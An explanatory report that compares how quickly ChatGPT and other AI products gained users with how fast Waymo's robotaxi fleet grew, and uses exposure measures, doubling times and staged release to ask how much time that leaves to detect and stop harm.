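# How fast AI products reach users compared with robotaxi fleets, and how much time that leaves to notice and stop harm

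## How ChatGPT and robotaxis reached the public

ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, opened to the public on 30 November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023, two months later. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, began as a Google project in 2009. It first offered driverless rides to the general public in October 2020 and took more than five years from then to reach 500,000 paid rides a week, in March 2026. The two totals are not directly comparable because one counts users and the other counts rides.

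The gap matters for safety because some faults in a new product are discovered only once people use it. The faster use grows, the more people a fault can affect before anyone understands and fixes it.

### Chatbots, robotaxis and staged release

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever a user writes. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said that human trainers had further trained the model by writing sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranking alternative answers from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to steer the model towards the answers people preferred. The announcement also listed known faults. ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and sometimes followed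 harmful instructions, and OpenAI expected its safety filter to miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. People could use ChatGPT for free in a web browser.

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. A computer steers and brakes using data from cameras, radar and laser sensors, and passengers order the car through an app, as with Uber. Remote staff step in when a car needs help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 such interventions in California between July and September 2026, about four for every hundred rides, based on data published by the state's Public Utilities Commission.

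In a staged release, a company limits access to a product, such as by number of users, number of cars or area of a city, and decides at the end of each stage whether to widen the limit. Waymo opens new cities this way. When it began service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, tens of thousands of people had signed up, and the company let them in gradually, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Companies can release software in stages too. In 2019 OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for signs of misuse during that time.

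The purpose of a staged release is to learn from a small amount of use before risking a large amount, which takes time. If a fault harms someone once in every 10,000 rides, and a company limits its fleet to 2,000 rides a day, the fault will harm someone about once every five days. A month-long stage should produce about six cases, but a one-day stage has about a four in five chance of producing none, and the company may well widen access believing that nothing is wrong.

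Even a month-long stage is too short if the people harmed take six weeks to complain. The detection lag is the time from the first harm until someone able to act knows about it. A stage has to last longer than this lag if the company is to consider the harm before widening access. The response lag is the time from that knowledge until the harmful use stops. How many more people are harmed during the response lag depends on how many the company has already let in.

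When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it used the phrase "iterative deployment" to describe releasing successive models. Experience with the earlier systems GPT-3 and Codex had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards, and experience with ChatGPT would shape the release of more capable systems. The announcement set no limit on how many people could use ChatGPT in the meantime.

### ChatGPT from launch to 1.2 billion weekly users

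OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become a mass product. On launch day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release" (reprinted in Willison, 2025). According to an account from inside the company (quoted in Willison, 2023), many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Some of those who did bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced that it had reached one million users within five days.

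The best-known estimate of ChatGPT's growth came two months later, when analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that it had passed 100 million monthly active users, meaning people, accounts or browsers that turn up at least once in a month. *The A.I. revolution is here* (Bove, 2023) reported the estimate along with the bank's comparison to TikTok, which took nine months to reach that number, and Instagram, which took about two and a half years. The analysts could not recall a faster rise in 20 years of following the internet. However, they were estimating from outside the company, and there are reasons to doubt the number.

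OpenAI itself later published weekly user counts, which are stricter than monthly counts because someone who uses ChatGPT once a month is counted in only about one week in four. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users a year after launch and 200 million in August 2024, according to the timeline in a Korean news report, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026).

Growth was steepest in 2025. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives about 400 million weekly users for February of that year, and dig.watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* gives 500 million for the end of March and 700 million for August. The Korean timeline gives only 500 million for August 2025, which looks like an error, because a study by OpenAI researchers and academic colleagues reports more than 700 million at the end of July. OpenAI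 (2025) put the number above 800 million at its annual developer conference in October. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, noted that Altman compared this with the 2023 figure of 100 million.

After that, growth slowed. ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, a little over four and a half months after the 800 million announcement. OpenAI had hoped for a billion by the end of 2025. In July 2026, The Information (2026) reported, based on figures the company had shared internally, that ChatGPT was only then about to reach a billion, seven months later than OpenAI had hoped.

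The date ChatGPT reached one billion users depends on what is counted. On 31 July, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) announced "more than one billion active users" without specifying weekly use. That figure included the company's other products, such as the programming tool Codex, according to the news agency AFP in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* places the weekly milestone in August, with reported dates ranging from the 6th to the middle of the month. By 8 September, OpenAI was reporting more than one billion weekly active users.

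The number had risen again three weeks later, when OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". In early December the company still reported over 1.2 billion, more than 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that the total may count some people more than once.

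Other chatbots have also grown quickly. According to company figures collected by The News in Data, Meta AI had a billion monthly users 20 months after its launch, and Google's Gemini had a billion after about 41 months. Both were built into apps and phones that people already used. Outside estimates can be much lower than company figures. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, while Google announced 900 million. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, began its rapid growth later. Similarweb, another measurement firm, estimates that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million in August 2026.

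### Waymo from research project to half a million rides a week

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In 2017 Waymo began giving rides to selected volunteers around Phoenix, Arizona. It added a paid service there at the end of 2018, at first with an employee behind the wheel. In October 2020 it began offering the general public rides with nobody in the driver's seat in part of the Phoenix area. It expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles over the next four years.

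By May 2024, fifteen years after the project began, Waymo was providing 50,000 paid rides a week. It reached 100,000 a week by August and 250,000 in April 2025. It provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and by February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026).

Waymo passed 500,000 paid robotaxi rides a week in March 2026. Oh (2026), in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, calculated that this was about 50 rides a minute, in some ten cities. The fleet had passed 3,000 cars in December 2025 and had driven 171 million miles in total by the end of that year.

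Since then, Waymo's service area has grown more visibly than its published ride count. The three openings of September 2026 brought the service to 14 cities, by Compton's count. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that the company added that area within a week in late October, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put the fleet at 4,000 cars that month, with 20,000 planned for the end of 2027. Yet in November 2026 Waymo still described its weekly total as "over half a million" paid rides, much the same as in March.

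Most of those cars operate in a few areas. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's breakdown by city, which shows more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco region, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Dallas had about 100 at the time, and Denver and San Antonio had a few dozen each.

California also has the most exact ride figures, because its regulator publishes them. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, its busiest month there so far. Hubbard converts that to about 51,000 rides a day, or 357,000 a week. That would be up to 70% of Waymo's rides nationwide if the weekly total was 500,000 or slightly more. September's figure was 50% higher than a year earlier, but July and August averaged only around 288,000 rides a week, and the third-quarter total was 3% below the second quarter's. The dip coincided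 with a pause of more than two months in freeway driving. Waymo ended the pause in late July but restored access only gradually.

Waymo had expected to be much further along. In December 2025 it wrote in *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) that it was on a path to one million rides a week by the end of 2026, and its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, repeated the forecast in February. With a month of 2026 left, the published figure was still "over half a million", and the target looked far off. The fleet was also smaller than planned. In October, Stumpf reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) that the company wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, twice as many as it then had.

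### Other robotaxi fleets

The robotaxi service most comparable to Waymo is Apollo Go, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. It reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, about as many as Waymo provided in April 2025. Tesla began a service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a handful of cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started offering some rides without the employee in January 2026. Low-volume production of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, began in April 2026, but Sherwood News reported in mid-June that the cars were not yet picking up passengers. Zoox, owned by Amazon, uses a vehicle without a steering wheel. It opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and then began admitting people from a waiting list in San Francisco. Its rides were free at first, so it was not yet running robotaxis under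 the definition above.

### The two records side by side

| Date | ChatGPT | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | | Google starts the project |
| October 2020 | | Driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix |
| 30 November 2022 | Launch | |
| December 2022 | 1 million users, after five days | |
| January 2023 | 100 million monthly users (UBS estimate) | |
| November 2023 | About 100 million weekly users | |
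| May 2024 | | 50,000 paid rides a week |
| August 2024 | 200 million weekly users | 100,000 paid rides a week |
| February 2025 | About 400 million weekly users | |
| March 2025 | 500 million weekly users | |
| April 2025 | | 250,000 paid rides a week |
| August 2025 | 700 million weekly users | |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million weekly users | |
| December 2025 | | Over 3,000 cars |
| February 2026 | 900 million weekly users | Over 400,000 rides a week |
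| March 2026 | | 500,000 paid rides a week |
| July 2026 | Over 1 billion active users of all OpenAI products; the weekly billion follows in August | |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly users | 1,528,823 rides in the month in California alone, about 357,000 a week |
| October 2026 | | About 4,000 cars |
| November 2026 | | "Over half a million" paid rides a week |

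## What counts as exposure

The number of users or cars, which many published figures report, is a poor measure of how much harm a product could do. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month adds as much to its monthly user count as someone who talks to it for three hours a day. A robotaxi counts as one car in the fleet whether it spends the day carrying passengers or waiting in a depot.

Exposure is the amount of use during which a harm could occur, and the best unit for it depends on the harm. If a security flaw could reveal users' chat histories, it makes sense to count the people reached. If a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose for a medicine, every question about a medicine is a new chance of harm, so it makes more sense to count questions. Other harms, such as a growing dependence on a chatbot for company, build up over hours of use, so the time people spend matters most.

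The gap between two products can be much larger when exposure is counted in visits than when it is counted in time. Similarweb estimated that in January 2023 ChatGPT had more than ten times the traffic of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented or famous characters. But the average visit to Character.AI lasted 26.5 minutes, against 7.4 minutes for ChatGPT. At those lengths, ten times as many visits would give ChatGPT only about three times as much total time.

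Products can also harm bystanders who never chose to use them. A robotaxi can hit a pedestrian or a cyclist. A chatbot user can request a fake image of a real person, and the harm to that person may grow as more people see it. User counts leave out these bystanders, and they can also miss people who use AI without meaning to. Goldman (2024), in *Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption*, pointed out that Google was already putting AI-written overviews in its search results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* warns that surveys can miss AI that comes inside other software.

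### The 100 million estimate

UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Inquirer Business, 2023) reports that the estimate relied on Similarweb's figure of about 13 million unique visitors a day in January 2023, more than double the December level. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* (Carr) says that UBS based the estimate "in part" on the firm's data. For ChatGPT's first month, UBS put monthly users at 57 million, according to *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* (Engadget).

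Similarweb detects devices through a network of contributors and counts each device as one unique visitor, according to its *Unique Visitors*. It then adds desktop and mobile visitors together without removing duplicates, so a student who used ChatGPT on a laptop and a phone would count twice. A family sharing one computer would count once.

There is also some evidence that Similarweb's numbers are too low. Jansen, Jung and Salminen compared them over a year for 86 websites with numbers from Google Analytics, a tool that site owners install on their own pages. Similarweb's average was 38.7% lower for unique visitors and 19.4% lower for visits. However, Google Analytics relies on browser cookies, and Similarweb argues that cookie-based counts are too high because people who delete their cookies are counted again as new visitors.

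The strongest reason to doubt the 100 million figure is a lower one reported by Kevin Roose of The New York Times on 3 February 2023. Citing two people who knew the figures, he wrote that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces the column. Willison (2023) considered Roose's user figure "a much more reliable number" than one from a company estimating traffic from outside.

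The two accounts differ even more on visits than on users. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* gives 616 million visits for January, or about 20 million a day, four times Roose's figure. His sources may have had slightly old numbers, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because Similarweb's estimate for December was already higher than his figure, at between eight and nine million visits a day. Either one source was far off or the two counted different things.

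OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users on 6 November 2023 (Brady, 2023, *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*). The UBS estimate of 100 million monthly users, made more than nine months earlier, could still be right. With 13 million visitors a day and 100 million over the month, the average visitor used ChatGPT on only about four days in January, so many of them would have been missing from the count in any given week. Growth also stalled for a time. Similarweb estimated that unique visitors fell by 5.7% in June and traffic to the site by 9.7% (Fortune, 2023).

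ChatGPT reached tens of millions of people in two months, probably between 30 million and 100 million. A fault that harmed one user in a million would have harmed about 30 people at the low end of that range and 100 at the high end.

### How much people use chatbots

Even an exact count of users would not show how much they use the product. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) tried to measure this in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. In August and November 2024, they surveyed more than 10,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, meaning programs that create text, images, audio or video on request. About 40% of respondents used it, but only 9% of respondents had used it every day of the previous week. Another 23% had used it on some days, and 7% not at all.

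The survey also asked employed people how long they used AI for work. Among those who did, about a third spent an hour or more on it each day they used it, and a fifth spent less than 15 minutes. From these answers, Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used AI during 1% to 5% of all working hours in the United States.

An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put use at 40% of adults and 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objected that the 40% would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for a single limerick in the past month, Goldman reported. Compared with the predictions people made after ChatGPT's launch, he wrote, this was "a glacial pace of adoption". He was right that the 40% figure shows little about how much people used AI. But most of the people counted were not such occasional users, since about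 four in five had used AI within the past week. The published version raised the estimates to 45% of adults and 1% to 7% of working hours.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the objection in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against assuming that all AI use in a risky profession is risky. In one survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

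They especially criticize a popular chart that compares ChatGPT's first 100 million users with the early growth of other services. Instagram and Facebook become useful only once a person's friends have joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription fee. ChatGPT was free and useful from the first day. They think the chart shows curious people trying something they had heard about, and that two months is too short for people to change how they work.

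The research group Epoch AI reads the adoption data differently. Its *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares ChatGPT with household technologies such as electricity, telephones and microwave ovens. If the historical trend had continued to 2022, a new technology would take about eight years to reach 10% of American households and ten and a half to reach 30%. Epoch estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT weekly in just under two years, and 30% about six months later. The comparison sets individuals against households, and Epoch inferred the American share from website visits. But the gap is wide enough to support its conclusion that people have taken up AI faster than almost any earlier technology.

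Epoch is less certain about how heavily each person uses AI. About 95% of ChatGPT's users had free accounts in April 2025, which gave little or no access to the best models. But Sam Altman said that the number of tokens (pieces of words) passing through OpenAI's systems grew fiftyfold between November 2023 and October 2024, while users roughly tripled at most. Epoch infers that the volume per user may have grown by as much as 20 times. However, the total may include software that other companies had built on OpenAI's models, and longer answers would raise it even if people asked no more questions. Surveys also disagree. Pew found little change in how often Americans used chatbots between 2022 and 2024, while Gallup found that the share using AI at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in June 2025. Epoch AI's later article *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* still described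 the evidence on intensity as limited, but said that people were probably using chatbots much more than before.

Newer surveys show that more people use AI, but that the depth of use at work has increased only modestly. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick et al., St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that the share of American adults using AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used it. But fewer than 3% of job tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who do them.

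The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of working hours in which AI helped rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. If these users work about as many hours as other people, AI helped with roughly 15% of their working time at the start and 16% at the end. Most of the increase in hours therefore came from new users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a similar pattern among American firms: 18% used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer business functions.

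All of this supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the economic question, but working hours are a poor measure of exposure to harm. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises a study of 1.5 million conversations, about 70% of use on consumer accounts is unrelated to work. Light use also protects people from some harms more than others. Someone who asks ChatGPT two questions a month is unlikely to become dependent on it, but could still be harmed by a wrong answer about a medicine. A company can also increase the use of a feature without waiting for people to change their habits. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that the use of thinking models rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and ChatGPT began choosing between models automatically.

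### Robotaxi miles without passengers

The number of rides measures a robotaxi service better than the number of cars, but it leaves out the driving between rides. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, 47.9% of them without a rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Empty cars drive to pick up passengers, return to depots or drive around while waiting for the next request. Hubbard suggests that the increase may have come from a fleet growing faster than demand, preparations for new areas or the pause in freeway driving, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

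Passengers were in Waymo's cars for about 17 million miles, while pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers shared the road with them for all 33 million. Total miles rose by 18% from the previous quarter while rides fell slightly, so counting rides would have suggested that exposure fell when it was rising for people on the street. Waymo's staff stepped in remotely 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so the need for remote help grew in proportion to total miles.

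The choice of unit also affects how safe the cars appear. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, counting any contact, however minor. The rate fell by about 41% per mile but by only 29% per ride, because the cars were driving more miles for each ride. The rate per mile is more useful to someone crossing the street. A passenger would be better served by a rate that counts only the collisions and miles with a rider on board.

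### Converting messages into rides

ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji and colleagues, the study that OpenAI's article summarises. That agrees with the 2.5 billion prompts a day that OpenAI confirmed to reporters, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. The 700 million weekly users therefore sent an average of about 26 messages each per week, although heavy users probably account for much of the total.

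Dividing the 18 billion messages by Waymo's 500,000 paid rides a week, the March 2026 figure, gives 36,000 messages for every ride.

The ratio depends heavily on the date and unit. In July 2025 Waymo was providing between 250,000 and 400,000 rides a week, which would make the ratio between 45,000 and 72,000 messages per ride. Counting miles instead of rides makes it much smaller. In California, Waymo's cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride, including miles without passengers. If that held everywhere, 500,000 rides a week would mean about 4.1 million miles, or roughly 4,400 messages per mile.

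None of these ratios says which product is more dangerous. For that, each message and each ride needs a probability of harm and a measure of how bad the harm would be:

expected harm = number of uses × probability of harm per use × severity of harm

Suppose one ride in 100,000 injures someone badly enough that they lose 100 days of normal life, and one message in 10 million gives bad advice that makes someone lose one day. Half a million rides a week would then injure five people, who would lose 500 days in total. Eighteen billion messages a week would lead to 1,800 lost days, more than three times as many. But if only one message in 100 million gave such advice, the total would be 180 days, and the robotaxis would be doing more harm, even though there would still be 36,000 messages for every ride.

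For robotaxis, part of this calculation can use real data from California, where there was one reported collision for about every 20,000 rides. If the rate were the same elsewhere, 500,000 rides a week would lead to about 25 reported collisions. ChatGPT would cause as many harmful events a week if only one message in about 730 million caused one. These figures don't account for severity, and most people would not consider a scraped bumper and a dangerous medical answer equally serious.

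An average over all messages also hides large differences in risk. A request to shorten an email carries almost no risk, while a message from someone in a mental health crisis may carry a great deal. OpenAI classes about 11% of ChatGPT use as "expressing", which mostly covers personal reflection, exploration and play. If a fault could do harm only in those conversations, the exposure would be about 2 billion messages a week instead of 18 billion. If it could do harm only when the user was in crisis, the exposure would be smaller still, but each message would carry much more risk.

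## Growth rates and sudden jumps

Exposure velocity is how fast exposure grows. Exposure can build up over months as people take up a product, or jump within hours when a company switches on a feature for everyone who already has an account. Steady growth is easiest to compare by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For a step increase, meaning a jump within hours or days, the useful measure of exposure velocity is the size of the jump.

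Calculating a doubling time takes two counts and the time between them:

doubling time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(growth factor)

The growth factor is the later count divided by the earlier one, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings. A service that grows from 100 million users to 800 million has grown eightfold, which is three doublings. If that takes 24 months, the doubling time is 24 / 3 = 8 months. The same formula applies to users and rides, so we can compare the growth of ChatGPT and Waymo on a common scale.

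### ChatGPT's first two months

ChatGPT reached one million users around 5 December 2022. If it had 100 million by the end of January, as UBS estimated, it grew a hundredfold in about 57 days. That is 6.6 doublings, or one every eight to nine days.

This figure is rough because OpenAI's count of one million covered all users since launch, while the UBS estimate covers a single month. With Roose's lower figure of 30 million users in early February, the doubling time would be about 12 days.

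Growth was also slowing during those two months. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million monthly users in its first month and 100 million in January. These estimates are at least comparable, and they imply a doubling time of about 38 days. The fastest doublings must have come in December, when ChatGPT was still small.

ChatGPT could not have kept growing at its launch rate. If its user count had kept doubling every eight or nine days, it would have exceeded the world's population before the end of March 2023. The next firm figure is the 100 million weekly users that OpenAI announced that November. Because the earlier figure counts monthly users, comparing the two does not give a reliable doubling time for the months in between.

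### Growth after the launch

From November 2023 onwards, the companies' own figures allow a comparison of like with like.

| Measure | Period | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 million to 200 million | 9 to 10 months |
| ChatGPT weekly users | August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 million to 400 million | about 6 months |
| ChatGPT weekly users | February to October 2025 | 400 million to 800 million | about 8 months |
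| ChatGPT weekly users | October 2025 to September 2026 | 800 million to 1.2 billion | about 20 months |
| Waymo paid rides a week | May to August 2024 | 50,000 to 100,000 | about 3 months |
| Waymo paid rides a week | August 2024 to April 2025 | 100,000 to 250,000 | about 6 months |
| Waymo paid rides a week | April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | about 11 months |
| Waymo rides in California | September 2025 to September 2026 | up 50% | about 20 months |

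ChatGPT's weekly users doubled about every eight months from November 2023 to October 2025. Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold from May 2024 to March 2026, doubling about every seven months. Measured from August 2024, the rates are even closer, with both doubling about every eight months. ChatGPT grew from 200 million weekly users that month to 900 million in late February 2026, and Waymo grew from 100,000 weekly rides to 500,000 in March 2026.

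After ChatGPT's launch period, the two products grew at similar proportional rates, but they still differ in scale. Between October 2025 and September 2026, ChatGPT added 400 million weekly users, or nearly eight million every week. Between May 2024 and March 2026, Waymo's weekly total rose by an average of fewer than 5,000 rides each week. If Waymo kept doubling every eight months, it would need about ten years to provide as many rides each week as ChatGPT users sent messages each week in July 2025, which would be more than two rides a week for every person on Earth.

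A product with a long doubling time can still gain many users each month. When ChatGPT was doubling every nine to ten months, in 2023 and 2024, it gained about 10 million weekly users a month. In the year to September 2026, its doubling time was twice as long, but it gained about 34 million a month. If a fault takes a month to find, the monthly gain is a better guide than the doubling time to how many new users will encounter the fault before it is found.

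These doubling times depend on round numbers that companies chose to announce. OpenAI's "over 800 million" users could have been 840 million, which would lengthen the latest doubling time from 20 months to 23. Estimates over short periods are even less reliable. ChatGPT's growth from October 2025 to February 2026 implies a doubling time of about 28 months, while its growth from February to September implies 17. Much of the later increase came between August, when it had one billion users, and the end of September, when it had 1.2 billion.

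Waymo's recent growth is harder to measure because the company has published only a minimum figure since March 2026. The California figures partly help, but they leave out the newer cities in other states, where growth may have been faster.

Annual totals can make growth look faster than it currently is. In its February funding announcement, Waymo (2026) quoted an investor who said it had tripled its weekly paid rides in a year. According to the investment research site Sacra, weekly paid rides a little more than doubled, from about 200,000 in early 2025 to 450,000 that December. Waymo's annual total did triple, but comparing two annual totals also includes growth during the earlier year.

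Forecasts also depend on the period used to measure growth. Waymo was providing 500,000 rides a week in March 2026. At its average growth rate since May 2024, it would have reached its target of one million that October, but at the rate of its most recent doubling, which took 11 months, it would have reached it in February 2027. Waymo's plan to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 requires an even sharper change. Its fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in December 2025 to 4,000 in October 2026, a doubling time of about two years. To reach 20,000 on schedule, the fleet would have to double every six months.

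### When use grows faster than users

ChatGPT's users and Waymo's rides have grown at similar rates, but other measures of exposure have grown faster. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars in California drove nearly twice as many miles in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while September's rides were up by only half. At those rates, exposure was doubling in a little over a year for pedestrians and in about 20 months for passengers.

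Chatbot use shows the same pattern. Google said its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in October 2025. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026), who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, said it had 950 million in July 2026, which means monthly users were doubling about every 16 months. He also said daily users had tripled in a year, which means they were doubling in less than eight months. People who already had the app were opening it on more days. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported that Gemini had reached one billion users by late October 2026.

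The volume of text has grown even faster. Altman reported a fiftyfold rise in tokens over the 11 months to October 2024, which means they doubled every two months, while ChatGPT's users were doubling every seven or eight months by Epoch AI's estimate. Customers' software sent 7 billion tokens a minute through Google's models in October 2025 and about 22 billion in July 2026, a doubling time of five to six months.

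Longer answers may account for some of this growth, but even if they account for half of the increase at OpenAI, the rest is still a 25-fold rise, far faster than the growth in users. So by volume of use, AI products have probably grown faster than robotaxis even since the launch period.

### The image surge of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator inside ChatGPT that made more realistic pictures and handled lettering better. It also proved very good at redrawing family photographs and memes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and within days those pictures were all over social media.

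OpenAI had intended to give the image generator to everyone, including people with free accounts, but it did not have enough computing capacity. By Friday, the company had temporarily limited how many images people could make, according to Nolan (2025) in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* (GPUs are the chips that run the model). Altman promised that free accounts would get three images a day "soon". OpenAI had temporarily reversed its decision to give them access, according to Morris (2025) in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*, and Altman publicly asked people to make fewer images because his staff needed sleep.

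The surge continued anyway, and on Monday 31 March Altman wrote that ChatGPT had "added one million users in the last hour" and that its first million had taken five days. Engadget's *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today* (2025) reported that sign-up problems had by then lasted more than a day.

About a week after the release, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said over 130 million people had used the generator and made more than 700 million images. Free users had limited access by then, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. Altman warned that the capacity shortage could still delay other products and interrupt the service.

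The million sign-ups in an hour were a small part of the increase in exposure, though they are the most quoted part of this story. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so they added 0.2%. The 130 million people who tried the image generator in its first week were equal to about a quarter of the weekly total, and most of them must have had accounts already. They made more than five images each on average, or over 1,000 images a second in total. If one image in a million had seriously harmed someone, that week would have produced about 700 cases of serious harm.

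OpenAI limited access during that week only because it was short of chips, and it lifted the limits as capacity allowed, without waiting for evidence about harm.

The dispute over pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli shows how little time there was to settle the rules. In the safety document for the new generator, OpenAI said it had added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. Hayao Miyazaki, a co-founder of Studio Ghibli, was alive and had called AI "an insult to life itself" in 2016. OpenAI responded that it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles". Yet when Fortune asked the free version for a picture in the Ghibli style, ChatGPT refused and cited its content policy. Three days after the release, ChatGPT's behaviour did not match OpenAI's stated rule, and millions of the pictures were probably already in circulation.

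### Later surges

Google reported that queries in the Gemini app tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025. If growth was steady over those three months, queries doubled about every two months, but a quarterly figure can't show whether most of the rise came within a few days. In May 2026 Google released Omni, a tool that makes video from other material, and by late July the number of people creating videos in the Gemini app each day had risen by 40%.

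Some of the largest increases come from putting AI into a product that people already use. In October 2025 Google extended AI Mode, which answers searches like a chatbot, to users around the world. By July 2026 it had more than a billion monthly users, Pichai said. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users, by The News in Data's count. The comparison is inexact because one figure is monthly and the other weekly, and AI Mode already had some users before October, but people could use AI Mode without signing up for a new product. Another feature, which answers questions about a YouTube video as it plays, had more than 140 million users in June 2026. About as many people tried ChatGPT's image generator in a week.

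A surge can also consist mainly of harmful use. Around the start of 2026, people used an image-editing feature of xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people.

### New models for existing users

A company can cause a step increase without gaining a single user or adding a feature, simply by replacing the model behind its product. Many faults belong to a particular model. A new one may give bad medical advice in situations that its predecessor handled well, or encourage a delusion that its predecessor would have questioned. Exposure to the new model's faults starts at zero on the day of release, whatever the size of the service:

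exposure to a model = number of users × uses per user × share of uses that go to the model

If OpenAI had replaced the model for all of ChatGPT's users at once in July 2025, the new model would have gone from handling no messages to handling 18 billion a week, without any change in the total number of users or messages. It would have handled more than 100 million messages in the first hour. The new model might well have been safer than the old one, but most of OpenAI's experience would have been with the old one.

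The switch takes longer when customers make it themselves, as software companies that build on someone else's model usually do. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, moved to the newest one within two months. Google's customers were slower. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from all Gemini traffic to less than half within about a month of the first 2.5 models' release, but it remained the most common version. For comparison, half of eligible iPhones had a new version of Apple's operating system after about five weeks, and 70% after five months.

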